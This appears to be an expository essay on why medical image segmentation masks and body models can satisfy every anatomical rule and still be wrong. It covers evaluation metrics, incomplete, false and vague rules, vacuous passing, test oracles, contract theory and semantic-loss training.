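# Why model outputs can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong: incomplete specifications in medical image segmentation and body modelling

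## How a model turns a medical image into labelled anatomy

Medical image segmentation divides a scan into named parts, such as liver, spine and background. A segmentation program takes in the image and produces a segmentation mask, a map of the same size that labels every pixel (or voxel, in a three-dimensional scan) as one structure or as background. For roughly the past decade, most of these programs have been neural networks, which learn the task from scans that experts have labelled by hand.

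Many of the networks' mistakes are easy to recognise because anatomy is regular. Heart muscle has no holes in it, for example, and a person has only one liver. Such regularities can be written as rules for a computer to enforce. *Cardiac Segmentation with Strong Anatomical Guarantees* (Painchaud, Skandarani and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that does this for the heart. It tests each mask against a fixed list of rules and replaces any mask that fails with the nearest shape that passes. In one ultrasound scan, the original mask hardly overlapped the real heart, and the replacement had no holes or duplicated parts but was still in the wrong place. It passed because the rules concern only the mask, and the program can check them without the image.

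### Labels one pixel at a time

Segmentation is a form of structured prediction, which *Advanced Structured Prediction* (Nowozin, Gehler and colleagues) describes as predicting information "composed of multiple interrelated parts". A segmentation mask of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 labels, and whether any one of them makes sense depends on the others. For example, a single pixel labelled as heart muscle in the middle of a lung is wrong, whatever the image looks like at that spot.

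Most networks still choose each pixel's label separately. *Automated cardiovascular magnetic resonance image analysis with fully convolutional networks* (Bai, Sinclair and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical one. The image passes through layers of small filters, with early layers responding to fine detail and later ones to coarser patterns. The network combines these responses to compute a probability for every possible label at each pixel, then assigns the most probable label. During training, the penalty at each pixel is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the label the expert chose. Training adjusts the filters to reduce the average penalty.

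Monteiro, Pawlowski and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, spell out what this penalty assumes. If *x* is the image, *y* the whole mask and *y<sub>i</sub>* the label of pixel *i* out of *S* pixels, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{S} p(y_i \mid x).$$

In other words, given the image, learning the true label of one pixel tells you nothing about the label next to it. Neighbouring pixels still usually get the same label, but only as a by-product of the network using the surrounding image to score each pixel. The penalty for a hole in the heart wall is the penalty for the pixels in it, with nothing added because they form a hole.

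A toy problem from the same paper shows the effect of treating pixels independently. It uses a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely correct labellings. The first seven pixels are always on, the last seven are always off, and the middle seven are either all on or all off. An independent model can learn that each middle pixel is on half the time, but not that all seven always match. Sampling the middle pixels is therefore like flipping seven separate coins, which all land the same way once in 64 tries on average, so nearly every sampled mask has a mix of on and off pixels in the middle that matches neither labelling. The highest log-likelihood (a measure of fit where higher is better) that an independent model can reach is 7 ln ½ ≈ −4.85, and the one Monteiro and colleagues trained reached −4.87. A model that let pixels vary together reached −0.93, against a maximum of ln ½ ≈ −0.69.

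Taking the most probable label at each pixel, as Bai and colleagues do, removes the speckle, but each pixel's label is still chosen independently of its neighbours'. Where the image is faint and two labels are nearly tied, small differences in probability determine each pixel's label, which can leave a gap in one place and a stray island in another. Bohlender, Oksuz and Mukhopadhyay (2021), in *A Survey on Shape-Constraint Deep Learning for Medical Image Segmentation*, list fragmented structures, topological inconsistencies and islands of pixels as the usual symptoms; Painchaud and colleagues add duplicated regions and abnormal concavities.

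Better networks have reduced these errors but not eliminated them. In *Preserving Anatomical Continuity*, Kalupahana, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared eight networks on the colon, which is one continuous tube. The best was nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures a segmentation network to suit each dataset. Its masks overlapped the experts' very well, yet 18% of its colons in one dataset and 23% in another were in disconnected pieces. They blame the loss of fine detail in the scans. They also suspect that training contributes, because the network is trained on patches of the scan and rewarded for overlap, which a small gap barely affects.

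### The heart in slices

Heart masks usually label three structures: the left ventricle, which pumps blood around the body; the right ventricle, which pumps it to the lungs; and the myocardium, or heart muscle. In these masks, the myocardium label covers only the wall around the left ventricle.

The left ventricle is shaped roughly like a blunt cone. Short-axis slices cut across the line from its broad base to its tip, while long-axis slices, common in ultrasound, run along that line. In the magnetic resonance (MRI) scans that Bai and colleagues used, a short-axis stack has about ten slices, each 8 mm thick with a 2 mm gap to the next, and pixels 1.8 mm wide. In a short-axis slice from the middle of the heart, the left ventricle is a disc, the myocardium is a closed ring around it, and the right ventricle is a crescent lying against the outside of the ring. Some rules follow almost directly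 from this geometry. For instance, the ring should be unbroken, and the left ventricle should touch neither the right ventricle nor the background. Painchaud and colleagues have sixteen such rules for the short-axis view.

### Scoring a mask

The commonest score compares areas. If *A* is the set of pixels a model assigns to a structure and *B* the set an expert assigned to it, the Dice score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

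Suppose the model marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 120, and they share 99. The Dice score is 2 × 99 / (100 + 120) = 0.90. The score ranges from 0, when the masks share no pixels, to 1, when they are identical.

The Hausdorff distance looks at outlines instead, and reports the single worst disagreement. Take each point on the model's outline, measure how far it lies from the nearest point on the expert's, and call the largest of these distances *h*(*A*, *B*). Measuring from the expert's outline to the model's gives *h*(*B*, *A*), and the Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two:

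$$H = \max\big(h(A, B),\ h(B, A)\big).$$

If every point on the model's outline lies within 2 mm of the expert's, but the expert's outline has a corner 9 mm from anything the model drew, the Hausdorff distance is 9 mm. The formula measures in both directions and takes the maximum so that it captures such gaps. A variant, HD95, uses the 95th percentile of the distances so that a few stray pixels do not determine the score.

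Doctors want neither number. They want to know how well the heart pumps, and the standard summary is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that a ventricle expels in one beat:

$$\text{EF} = \frac{V_{\text{full}} - V_{\text{empty}}}{V_{\text{full}}}.$$

In MRI, each volume is the number of voxels in the ventricle multiplied by the volume of one voxel, measured when the ventricle is fullest (end-diastole) and emptiest (end-systole). Among people of normal weight, Bai and colleagues found mean left-ventricular volumes of 143 mL and 60 mL, which gives an ejection fraction of 83 / 143, or 58%. Overestimating the smaller volume by 7 mL, which is about how much two of their human experts differed on average, lowers the result to 53%.

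These scores can conflict. A mask may have exactly the right volume and not overlap the organ at all, as Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) illustrate in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*.

### What the experts drew

Each of these comparisons needs a reference annotation, a mask made by a person. In Bai and colleagues' study, eight observers traced the outlines in the 93,500 images, following a written procedure and guided by three senior investigators. Three experts also independently annotated images from 50 of the subjects, so the network's disagreement with people can be compared with people's disagreement with each other.

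| Short-axis heart MRI | Network against expert | Expert against expert |
|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, Dice | 0.94 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Myocardium, Dice | 0.88 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Right ventricle, Dice | 0.90 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Right ventricle, Hausdorff distance | 7.3 mm | 7.1–7.6 mm |
| Left-ventricular ejection fraction, mean difference | 3.2 points | 3.0–3.8 points |

Experts disagree partly because the image doesn't always show exactly where a boundary lies. Scans are noisy, and the boundary between two tissues may be a gradient several pixels wide. Two analysts reviewing Bai and colleagues' results judged that network and expert agreed well on 85% and 92% of slices from the middle of the heart, but on only 40% and 33% of slices from its base, where the outlines are more complicated. In ultrasound, *Deep Learning for Segmentation using an Open Large-Scale Dataset in 2D Echocardiography* (2019)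 reports Dice scores between experts from 0.82 to 0.93 and Hausdorff distances from 6.0 to 8.8 mm. Experts who outlined the same image twice matched themselves better than they matched each other, by 2.6 mm on average, so some of the variation comes from stable differences in how people draw.

Reference annotations also contain plain mistakes. In the two datasets that Kalupahana and colleagues used, 40 of 467 and 50 of 413 annotations showed the colon in disconnected pieces, and in some scans the network's segmentation looked more accurate than the reference.

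So there is no single true mask to match pixel for pixel. A mask can sensibly be called correct if it agrees with the patient's anatomy about as closely as competent experts agree with one another. For heart MRI, Painchaud and colleagues put that level of agreement at a Dice score of 0.90 and a Hausdorff distance of 9.3 mm.

### Bodies from a few numbers

A different family of models describes the outside of the body. *Human Mesh Modeling for Anny Body* (2025) defines a parametric body model as "a deformable surface mesh controlled by pose and shape parameters". The most widely used is SMPL, whose mesh has 6,890 points according to *SOMA* (2026). A short list of shape and pose numbers determines the position of every point. The model starts from a template body in a rest pose. The shape numbers move the points along directions learned from body scans, making the figure taller or heavier,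 for example. The pose numbers set the rotation at each joint, and every point moves with a weighted mixture of the bones near it. A final correction adjusts the surface for the pose, because flesh around a joint such as the elbow changes shape when the joint bends.

To recover a body from a photograph or video, a program searches for the numbers that produce a body matching the picture, or a network predicts them directly. With either method, the mesh always has the same points joined in the same way, so unlike a mask, it can't be missing a leg or have a second head. But the calculation allows any joint rotation, including one that bends a knee the wrong way.

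Newer models change what the numbers stand for. Anny builds its shapes from body measurements and covers infants to the elderly, and *MHR* (2025) separates the skeleton from the surface so users can set each independently. *From Skin to Skeleton* (2025) places a properly scaled skeleton inside any SMPL body and moves both with the same pose numbers, which matters for studying joints and not just animating skin.

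### Where segmentation models stand

On common structures in ordinary scans, the best networks now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *Cardiac Digital Twins at Scale from MRI* (2025) reports Dice scores of 0.95, 0.89 and 0.91 for the left ventricle, its muscle and the right ventricle, slightly above the 0.93, 0.88 and 0.88 an earlier study found between observers. *The MYOSAIQ Challenge* (2026), which compared competing methods with a second expert, found a similar result for the left ventricle under controlled conditions, but worse results for the muscle and for tissue damaged by a heart attack.

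Progress has come partly from foundation models, which first learn from very large collections of images and are then adapted to a particular task. Harsy, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *nnFoundation*, trained one on 2.1 million scans. Across 34 segmentation datasets it beat nnU-Net by an average of 1.9 Dice points (hundredths of the score), while none of the rival foundation models they tested beat nnU-Net. The larger benefit may be robustness to unfamiliar data. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, found that on all eight test sets from outside the training data, an adapted foundation model did better than networks trained from scratch, though those networks drew more precise boundaries on familiar data and missed fewer small lesions.

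Unusual anatomy is still hard to segment. In patients born with an underdeveloped right ventricle, the specialised network in *SV-Cine* (2026) had a median Dice score of 0.56 for that chamber. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) shows a case in which the network labelled part of a large mass beside a kidney as kidney, giving a kidney volume of 416 mL instead of 96 mL.

In *Mirror Stress Test of TotalSegmentator and CADS*, Rassekh (2026) flipped abdominal scans left to right, which imitates situs inversus, a condition found in about one person in 10,000. The two tools he tested each label more than a hundred structures across the body. On the flipped scans, both failed to find the spleen and found only part of the liver. In the scan he illustrates, each tool had swapped the liver and spleen labels. Counting the labelled organs would be unlikely to catch this swap, because both labels are still present.

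### Why people write rules

Masks are rarely the end product. Surgeons use them to plan operations, and radiotherapy teams use them to plan treatment. Hospitals measure organ volumes from them, and researchers use them to build simulations. The cardiac twins project made heart meshes of about 55,000 volunteers for that purpose. Software that uses a mask generally assumes it is correct. *CineMR* (2026), a system that assesses heart scans, measures the heart from a mask and then classifies the disease by fixed criteria. When the mask made the left ventricle too large or too small, the system could choose the wrong diagnostic category even though its reasoning from the measurements was sound.

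Errors in the ejection fraction can also put patients on the wrong side of the thresholds doctors use. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) applied the same calculation to masks from different models for 100 patients. The best model put 18 patients on the wrong side of the 40% threshold, and another put 35. Not all of this error comes from segmentation, since ejection fractions calculated from the experts' masks were also off by 8.1 points on average, compared with 8.9 for the best model.

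Dice scores and Hausdorff distances cannot catch a bad mask before anyone relies on it, because they need a reference mask and a new patient does not have one. Bai and colleagues estimate that a trained expert needs about 20 minutes per heart to make one, and the network was supposed to save that labour. A rule against holes or a second liver needs only the mask, so a computer can apply it to every scan.

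## What passing a set of rules does and does not establish

Suppose a program checks a new heart mask and finds no holes, duplicate parts or forbidden contacts. A doctor deciding how far to trust the mask needs to distinguish three properties.

A mask is *valid* if it passes every rule in use. It is *plausible* if it could show the anatomy of some real body. It is *correct* if it is plausible and matches the patient's anatomy in this image about as closely as experts' masks match one another. Correctness requires plausibility because a one-pixel hole in the heart muscle is implausible but barely changes a Dice score.

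A segmentation can satisfy all sixteen of Painchaud and colleagues' short-axis rules and still be wrong. The rules cover holes, the number of parts, contacts between parts, sharp concavities and roundness, but not size. Pixels in the study's MRI data are about 1.5 mm wide, so a well-formed heart 240 pixels across would pass, even though it would be about 36 cm wide.

| Mask | Valid | Plausible | Correct |
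|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle with a stray hole in it | No | No | No |
| Well-formed heart 36 cm wide | Yes | No | No |
| Expert's mask of a different patient | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expert's mask of this patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Call a rule *true* if every plausible mask passes it. Let *V* be the set of valid masks, *P* the set of plausible ones and *C*(*x*) the set of masks that are correct for image *x*. If every rule on the list is true, then

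$$C(x) \subseteq P \subseteq V.$$

A mask that fails a true rule is outside *V*, and therefore also outside *P* and *C*(*x*), so it must be wrong. A mask that passes every rule is in *V*, but it can still be wrong, because *V* is the largest of the three sets and includes masks outside *C*(*x*).

Passing the rules is still some evidence that a mask is correct, and that evidence is stronger when the network breaks the rules more often. If a share *p* of a network's masks is correct and a share *q* is valid, the share of valid masks that are correct is *p*/*q*. In Painchaud and colleagues' tests, one of the most accurate networks produced 128 invalid masks in 1,076 slices, so *q* was 0.88. If 80% of its masks were correct (a figure chosen for illustration), a pass would raise the chance that a given mask was correct to 91%. Another network produced only 55 invalid masks, and the same calculation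 gives 84%. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when a network makes fewer obvious mistakes. If a repair program makes every mask valid, *q* is 1, and passing no longer helps distinguish good masks from bad ones.

### A heart in the wrong place

Rules about holes, contacts and shape do not restrict where the heart is in the image. Painchaud and colleagues' masks are 256 pixels wide and 256 high. If the heart fits in a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the box's left edge can be at any of 256 − 100 + 1 = 157 columns and its top edge at any of 157 rows, which gives 157 × 157 = 24,649 positions. Moving the box creates no holes, breaks no contacts and changes no outlines, so a heart that passes the rules at one position passes them at every other.

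Only positions close to the true one are correct. As a rough estimate, treat the heart as a solid square 100 pixels wide. If the mask is *a* pixels too far to one side and *b* pixels too high or low, then

$$\text{Dice} = \left(1 - \frac{a}{100}\right)\left(1 - \frac{b}{100}\right).$$

The square scores at least 0.90, the level of agreement between experts, only when *a* + *b* is 10 or less. This is true of 221 positions, or 0.9% of the total.

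A small shift lowers the Dice score more for the heart muscle because the muscle is thin. For a ring *t* pixels thick, a small shift of *d* pixels gives a Dice score of about 1 − 2*d*/(π*t*). If the ring is 10 pixels thick, a shift of two pixels lowers the score to 0.87, the bottom of the range that Bai and colleagues found between experts for this structure. Only 13 positions lie within two pixels of the true one. At the other 24,636, the mask still passes every rule, but the muscle is in the wrong place.

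Painchaud and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the original segmentation has the heart's position and orientation roughly right. This is because the program centres each mask before processing it, and finds the centre from the mask itself.

A rule that the heart must lie near the middle of the image would exclude the corners. But patients lie in different places in the scanner, so a rule that held for all of them would have to allow every position where a heart appears in some scan. Most of those positions would be wrong for any one patient.

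### Incomplete, false, vague or underspecified

A list of rules is *incomplete* if it admits outputs that its writers would reject. A small example comes from software. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether language models can turn a written programming problem into a formal specification, a set of conditions that a computer can check. One problem required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, and a model wrote the condition that the two numbers must not both be even. Every correct answer meets that condition, but so does the pair (3, 6), which has 3 as a common factor.

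A *false* rule has the opposite fault, because it rejects something real. Another specification in *Verus-SpecGym* rejected correct solutions. In anatomy, the rule that the liver lies on the right is false for people with situs inversus, so a mask that breaks it may still be correct. A specification can also be too loose and too strict at once. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an example for a program that finds the largest number in a list. The specification accepts any sufficiently large number as the answer but excludes empty lists, which the program handles properly.

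A *vague* rule leaves the exact test open. For example, "the muscle is in one piece" doesn't specify whether two pixels that touch only at a corner are connected. Byrne, Clough and colleagues (2021), in *A persistent homology-based topological loss for CNN-based multi-class segmentation of CMR*, illustrate this with a small image that has three separate pieces if corners don't count as contact, and one piece with a hole in it if they do. The choice made no real difference to their training method, but it could decide whether a particular mask passes. Coding the rule always fixes an answer, and a careless choice can turn a vague rule into a false or incomplete one.

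*Underspecification* in machine learning concerns the choice of model, though it sounds like the same problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random values from which the last stage of training began. The models performed almost identically on 3,712 ordinary test images. Their accuracy varied significantly more (*p* = 0.007) on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, because training had not selected for performance on that camera.

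D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a defect in the training data that misleads every model in the same way. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model that fitted those images as well as possible would have used the ink.

Underspecification means that training can produce any of several models that fit the data equally well, while incompleteness means that a check can let wrong outputs through. A complete check would catch an underspecified model's errors, but an incomplete check can miss errors from any model. Rules can also reduce underspecification by excluding some of the models that fit equally well. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies prostate cancer risk models whose predictions did not rise or fall steadily with a risk factor as expected.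 Requiring a steady trend excludes those models, though many others may remain.

Segmentation networks also vary from one training run to the next, which matters when researchers claim that one network beats another. An earlier analysis estimated that 53% of segmentation papers had a more than 5% risk of making such a claim falsely. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extends that analysis to include the variation between runs.

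### Why lists of rules stay incomplete

An incomplete list of rules might just be unfinished, since anyone who finds a gap can add a rule. The argument that gaps will remain has five premises, which vary considerably in strength: lists are finite, most rules don't depend on the image, some anatomical knowledge is hard to write down, plausibility comes in degrees, and some rules hold only under certain conditions.

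Finiteness is the weakest explanation for incomplete specifications, because a short rule can cover any number of cases, even when there are too many to inspect. A 256 by 256 mask with four labels, for example, has 4<sup>65,536</sup> possible versions, a number more than 39,000 digits long. If a program should square its input, "the output equals the input times itself" is a complete specification. Proof tools can confirm completeness for small programs. *SpecAgent* (2026) considers two calls to a function with the same input and tries to prove that any two results allowed by the specification are equal. *DafnyCert* (2026) can also show that a specification is incomplete, by finding an input on which two programs both meet it but return different results.

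For some parts of anatomy, a finite list of rules can completely specify a narrow property. Byrne and colleagues note that in a two-dimensional heart mask, describing each structure and each pair of structures determines the topology, meaning how many pieces and holes there are and how the parts connect. Such a list may still leave size and position unconstrained.

Even in a small domain, a program can pass verification and still be wrong. *DafnyCert* recounts a study of three formally verified distributed systems. The researchers used a small patch to stop one system from removing duplicate requests, and the broken version still passed verification. Even a specification that permits exactly one answer may permit the wrong one. *SpecRL* notes that its measures compare a specification with a program, so they cannot recover an intention missing from the code.

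#### Rules that ignore the image

If every rule on a list holds for all correct masks and uses only the mask, never the image, then passing the list cannot establish that a mask is correct for a particular patient. Take two patients whose hearts differ enough that no mask is correct for both. Each patient's correct masks pass every rule. Because the rules don't use the image, those masks also pass for the other patient, for whom they are wrong. Adding more rules of this kind cannot fix the problem, because the same argument applies to the longer list.

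Rules that use the image can reject many more incorrect masks. In many heart MRI scans blood is brighter than muscle, so a rule could compare brightness inside the left ventricle with brightness in the wall around it. That would reject most of the 24,649 positions. To reject every incorrect position and shape, however, the rule would have to find the heart's boundary from the pixels, even in the faint regions where experts disagree, which is the task the network was supposed to perform. A perfect test would amount to a perfect segmentation program, since a computer could in principle try masks until one passed.

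#### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Experts may recognise things about anatomy that they cannot easily state. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, provide indirect evidence. They recruited 864 people to outline surgical instruments in 14,040 images, using one of three sets of instructions: a short text, a longer text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone did not reduce severe errors (annotations with a score of zero), which changed by a median of +0.4% across the five annotation providers. Adding pictures to the longer text reduced them by a median of 34%.

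The task involved tools, not organs, and 708 of the annotators were crowd workers, who may have skimmed the longer text. But the longer text did little to help professional annotators either. People evidently learned something from the pictures that they had not learned from this text, but this does not show that no text could have taught it.

People also leave out knowledge that is easy to write down. Byrne and colleagues start with rules for each part of the heart in a short-axis image: one right ventricle, one left ventricle, and one piece of muscle with a single loop. A segmentation that put the left ventricle beside the ring of muscle would satisfy all of these rules, although anatomy students know that the ventricle belongs inside it. They therefore add rules for pairs of parts, including one that requires the muscle and left ventricle together to form a single piece with no hole. The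 objection to the tacit-knowledge premise is right in this case, because a rule could fix the omission once somebody noticed it. But we can't tell from the list of rules how many omissions nobody has noticed.

#### Plausibility by degrees

There is no exact thickness below which a heart wall becomes impossible, but a computable rule still needs a cutoff. Painchaud and colleagues set their cutoffs from the training data so that no clinically relevant mask failed. Their MRI training set covers 100 patients, both healthy and ill. Looser cutoffs are less likely to reject rare but real anatomy, though they let more errors through.

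Software testers can postpone the choice by using a probabilistic test. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines this as a test that returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Such a score represents degrees of plausibility better, but someone still has to decide which scores should trigger a review of the mask. The cutoff hardly matters when the errors in question differ greatly from real anatomy.

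#### Rules with conditions

Some rules are true only for certain images. Painchaud and colleagues' rules for short-axis images don't allow the left ventricle to touch the background, while their rules for long-axis images allow contact up to a limit. *A Topological Loss Function for Deep-Learning based Image Segmentation using Persistent Homology* (2019) trains a network to draw the heart muscle as a ring, and uses only slices from the middle of the heart so that every image shows roughly the same anatomy.

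The rule avoids the false alarms if it requires the muscle to form a ring only in slices from the middle of the heart. The program then has to determine whether a slice comes from there, and the rule doesn't check slices that don't.

### Passing because a rule does not apply

A conditional statement is vacuously true when its condition is false, and a mask can pass a rule in the same way. One example comes from *MedSAM2-Anatomy* (Garcia-Henao, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), which combines two existing networks to segment the hip and shoulder. The first network makes a rough mask of each bone, and the second refines it. If the scan cuts off one side of the body, the first network may return a tiny sliver for the missing bone. Starting from that sliver, the second network can label the bone on the other side instead.

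To prevent this, the system compares the rough mask of each bone with that of its left or right partner. It uses the mask only if

$$|M_{\text{bone}}| \geq 0.15\,|M_{\text{partner}}|,$$

where the bars denote volume. The slivers had between 0.03% and 4.7% of their partner's volume, and genuine pairs on whole-body scans were nearly equal, so the 15% cutoff falls in a wide empty gap. In a test on 30 structures, the rule left 27 unchanged and repaired the worst failure, raising the Dice score of one left femur from 0.22 to 0.94.

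If a surgeon asks for the left femur only, the system has no right femur to compare it with, so the rule accepts even a sliver. Garcia-Henao and colleagues call the test "vacuous" in this case, and also when the partner's rough mask is empty. Two slivers of similar size would pass too, because the rule compares the bones only with each other. On the public datasets, where both sides were always present, the rule never rejected anything. This is good evidence that it accepts normal cases, but little evidence of which errors it would catch.

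A mask can also pass the heart rules vacuously. A blank mask always passes the rules against holes, duplicate parts and forbidden contacts as Painchaud and colleagues word them, because a missing left ventricle has no holes, has no duplicate and touches nothing. A rule requiring a left ventricle would catch a blank mask in the middle of the heart, but a stack of slices can extend past the heart's tip, where a blank mask is correct, so the rule would also need a condition specifying which slices it applies to.

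In program verification, a specification usually consists of a precondition, which describes the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which describes acceptable outputs. *VerusEval* (2026) explains that any program passes if no input can meet the precondition or if every output meets the postcondition. The shortest example in *SpecRL* is the postcondition "ensures true", which every output meets.

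A checker can avoid the confusion by reporting "not tested" separately from "passed". Barr and colleagues' definition of a test allows for this, since a test may give no answer for some cases. For example, if five of sixteen rules do not apply to a mask and it meets the rest, the checker would report eleven passed and five not tested.

### Incomplete in practice, possible in principle

The best objection to this argument is that the expert's own mask is already a complete specification for many images. The rule would be that a model's mask must agree with the expert's about as closely as another expert's would, which determines position, size and shape together. For a scan with a reliable annotation, this rule is close to the definition of a correct mask.

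A new patient has no annotation, and existing annotations contain errors. Byrne and colleagues point out places in two public heart datasets where the reference masks connect the left and right sides of the heart, probably because of manual drawing errors. A set of annotated scans also doesn't determine what a network should do with the next scan. Many networks can reproduce the annotations about equally well but differ on unfamiliar images. D'Amour and colleagues measured this problem, called underspecification.

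A complete specification exists in principle, because digital images of a given size are finite in number and a table could pair each one with its correct masks, though nobody could build it. But true rules that don't depend on the image logically can't single out its correct masks, however many rules there are. In practice, lists of rules meant to capture plausible anatomy also have gaps. A complete list for the heart may be possible, but a list of sixteen rules still allows a heart 36 cm wide, and a designer who closed the last gap would have no general way to know that none remained.

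A specification can still be more or less complete. Across 420 tasks from 121 software projects, *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) measures completeness by how many defective programs a specification rejects while still accepting correct ones. A similar score for anatomical rules would be the share of known wrong masks that the rules reject. This score would depend heavily on which wrong masks were collected. Painchaud and colleagues' list would score close to 100% on masks with holes and zero on well-formed hearts in the wrong place.

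### Contracts and test oracles

Economists and lawyers have long studied a similar problem in contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, draw on that work to discuss reward functions, the formulas that score an AI agent's behaviour during training. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible circumstance, but real contracts, they write, are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete". Their example is an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which seems complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

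They list several reasons why contracts have gaps, and most have a counterpart in medical image segmentation. Drafters fail to think of a circumstance, much as a list of rules for separate structures omits the left ventricle's place inside the ring of myocardium. They decide that covering a rare case isn't worth the effort. They leave out terms that a court could not verify, just as a program with only the mask cannot verify that the mask matches the position of the patient's heart. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and expect a third party to fill it later, much as a hospital has a radiologist review masks after an automatic check.

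Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A court can read "peas" as edible peas without a clause about rot, but a rule-checking program applies only the conditions in its code. The comparison is weaker on motive, because someone who signs a contract may look for gaps to exploit, whereas a network trained without the rules makes errors that fall into the gaps by accident. Training the network or repairing its masks to satisfy the rules can change that, because the process then favours any output that passes.

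Software testing has a closer parallel, known as the oracle problem. A test oracle is a procedure that tells correct behaviour of a program from incorrect behaviour, and the problem is that testers often have no automatic one. Barr and colleagues compare any real oracle *D* with an ideal oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody can know except in trivial cases. For a piece of behaviour *a*, they define

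$$\text{sound: } D(a) \Rightarrow G(a), \qquad \text{complete: } G(a) \Rightarrow D(a).$$

A sound oracle accepts only correct behaviour, and a complete one accepts all correct behaviour. By these definitions, which *VerusEval* also uses, a list of true anatomical rules is complete but not sound. *SpecRL* instead calls a specification "complete" if it admits no unwanted behaviour. A contract or a list of rules is incomplete in this second sense.

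Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 concerned oracles based on a formal specification, 245 concerned oracles derived from other material, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 concerned implicit oracles, which detect obvious faults such as crashes. Rules about holes and duplicate organs most resemble implicit oracles. A tester can recognise a crash without knowing the correct output, but a program that doesn't crash can still compute the wrong answer.

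The remaining 56 publications were about testing with no automatic oracle. Barr and colleagues write that when the other methods fall short, "the final source of test oracle information remains the human". For a heart segmentation, that means an expert comparing the mask with the scan.

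## Building constraints into a model, and how much they determine

Designers can use rules to test finished outputs, but they can also build them into a model so that it produces fewer invalid outputs, or none. They can penalize invalid outputs during training, adjust the network each time it makes a prediction, or replace its last layer with one that gives invalid outputs zero probability. Painchaud and colleagues' heart program instead repairs finished masks. A *hard* constraint holds in every output a model can produce, whereas a *soft* constraint only makes violations less likely.

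Much of the evidence on these methods comes from puzzles and language tasks rather than medical scans. In a puzzle, researchers can state the rules exactly and know the one right answer, so they can count separately how many outputs follow the rules and how many are right.

### A penalty during training

Ordinary training scores each output separately. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, add a penalty called the semantic loss, which shrinks as the outputs become more likely to satisfy a rule. Suppose a network answers several yes-or-no questions and gives probability *p<sub>i</sub>* to a "yes" on question *i*. For a rule α, the semantic loss is

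$$L(\alpha, p) \propto -\log \sum_{x \models \alpha}\ \prod_{i:\,x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i = 0} (1 - p_i),$$

where *x* is a complete set of answers, 1 means yes, 0 means no, and *x* ⊨ α means that *x* satisfies the rule. The products give the probability of getting exactly the answers in *x* if each answer came from a separate weighted coin toss. The sum adds up those probabilities over all valid sets of answers. The negative logarithm then turns a high total into a small penalty.

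For example, suppose a network assigns one organ in a scan a probability of 0.8 for "liver", 0.3 for "spleen" and 0.1 for "kidney". The rule is that exactly one label must apply.

| Valid answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Liver only | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| Spleen only | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
| Kidney only | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 |
| Total | 0.572 |

The penalty is −ln 0.572, or about 0.56. Training then minimises the existing loss plus *w* times the semantic loss, where the designer chooses the weight *w*.

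The semantic loss falls to zero if the network assigns a probability of 1 to liver and 0 to every other organ, but also if it does the same for spleen. Xu and colleagues prove that this holds for every valid output, so only the ordinary loss, which uses the expert's label, can push the network towards the right organ.

The penalty can still improve accuracy when labels are scarce. Xu and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 images, and it classified 78.5% of test images correctly. When they also applied the exactly-one rule to the unlabelled images, accuracy rose to 98.4%. The rule penalises predictions that split probability between digits, which tends to move the network's decision boundaries into the gaps between groups of similar images. With every training image labelled, the rule made almost no difference (99.34%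 without it and 99.36% with it). A general penalty on uncertainty reached 96.3% with 100 labels, so most of the gain seems to have come from making the network's predictions more confident, and less from the rule's logical content.

When a rule allows many outputs, a network can satisfy it by spreading probability across them. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension that also penalises uncertainty among the valid outputs. This pushes the network towards a single valid output, though not necessarily the right one.

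The sum in the formula can also take a very long time to compute, because it has a term for each valid output. Ahmed and colleagues reduce the work by converting the rule into a circuit, a diagram of additions and multiplications that reuses repeated parts of the calculation. The computing time is then proportional to the size of the circuit. Many practical rules have small circuits, but in the worst case the circuit's size grows exponentially with the size of the rule.

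### Adjusting the network for one input

A penalty in training affects the network's general behaviour, but a particular prediction can still break the rule. *Gradient-based Inference for Networks with Output Constraints* (Lee, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) introduced gradient-based inference, which continues to adjust the network after training, separately for each input.

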